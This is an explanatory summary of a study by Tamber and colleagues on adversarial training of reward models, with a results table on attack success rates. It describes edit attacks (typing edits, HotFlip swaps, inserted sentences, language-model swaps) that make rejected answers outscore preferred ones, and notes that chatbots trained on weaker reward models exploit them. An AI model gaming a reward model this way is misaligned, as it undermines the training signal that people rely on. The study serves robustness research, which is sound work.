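Tamber and colleagues tested retrained reward models on attacks that the models hadn't been trained against. They trained several versions of a three-billion-parameter model, each against one kind of edit. For typing edits, HotFlip swaps and inserted sentences, training penalised the square of any rise in an answer's score after a single edit. For shifted embeddings, training minimised the ordinary loss on the original text plus the loss after a small shift chosen to increase it. Each test edited a rejected answer for up to 512 steps, trying 256 candidates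 at each step and stopping if the answer outscored the one that people preferred. The table gives the success rates of three attacks and accuracy on two ordinary benchmarks.

| Edits used in training | Random typing edits | HotFlip swaps | Swaps from a language model | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 63.3% |
| Random typing edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 63.0% |
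| HotFlip swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 63.2% |
| Shifted embeddings | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 63.3% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 63.4% |
| All four kinds | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 62.9% |

Each kind of training helped at least a little against every attack, and ordinary accuracy hardly changed. But no version held out against swaps suggested by a language model, which none of them had trained on. The combined training did slow this attack, raising the average from 49 steps to 83. A test that stopped after 50 steps would probably have shown a large fall in the attack's success rate and underestimated how often it eventually succeeds.

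Some of these successes may be real improvements, because a language model that suggests words that fit for up to 512 steps can turn a bad answer into a better one. Tamber and colleagues suggest that many single swaps of this kind that raise the score might be valid in context.

The combined training also helped when the reward model was used to train a chatbot. With eight-billion-parameter models, a language-model judge preferred this chatbot in 46% of comparisons and one trained with the ordinary reward model in 40% to 43%, depending on the strength of the KL penalty. The chatbot also stayed closer to its original version, which suggests that it found fewer ways to exploit the reward model.

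A stronger reward model doesn't replace adversarial training. Tamber and colleagues attacked three Skywork models trained on 26 million preference pairs and, as far as they knew, without adversarial training. The model with 3 billion parameters was generally harder to fool than those with 1 billion or 8 billion. Inserting an irrelevant sentence into a good answer raised its score more often as the models got larger.
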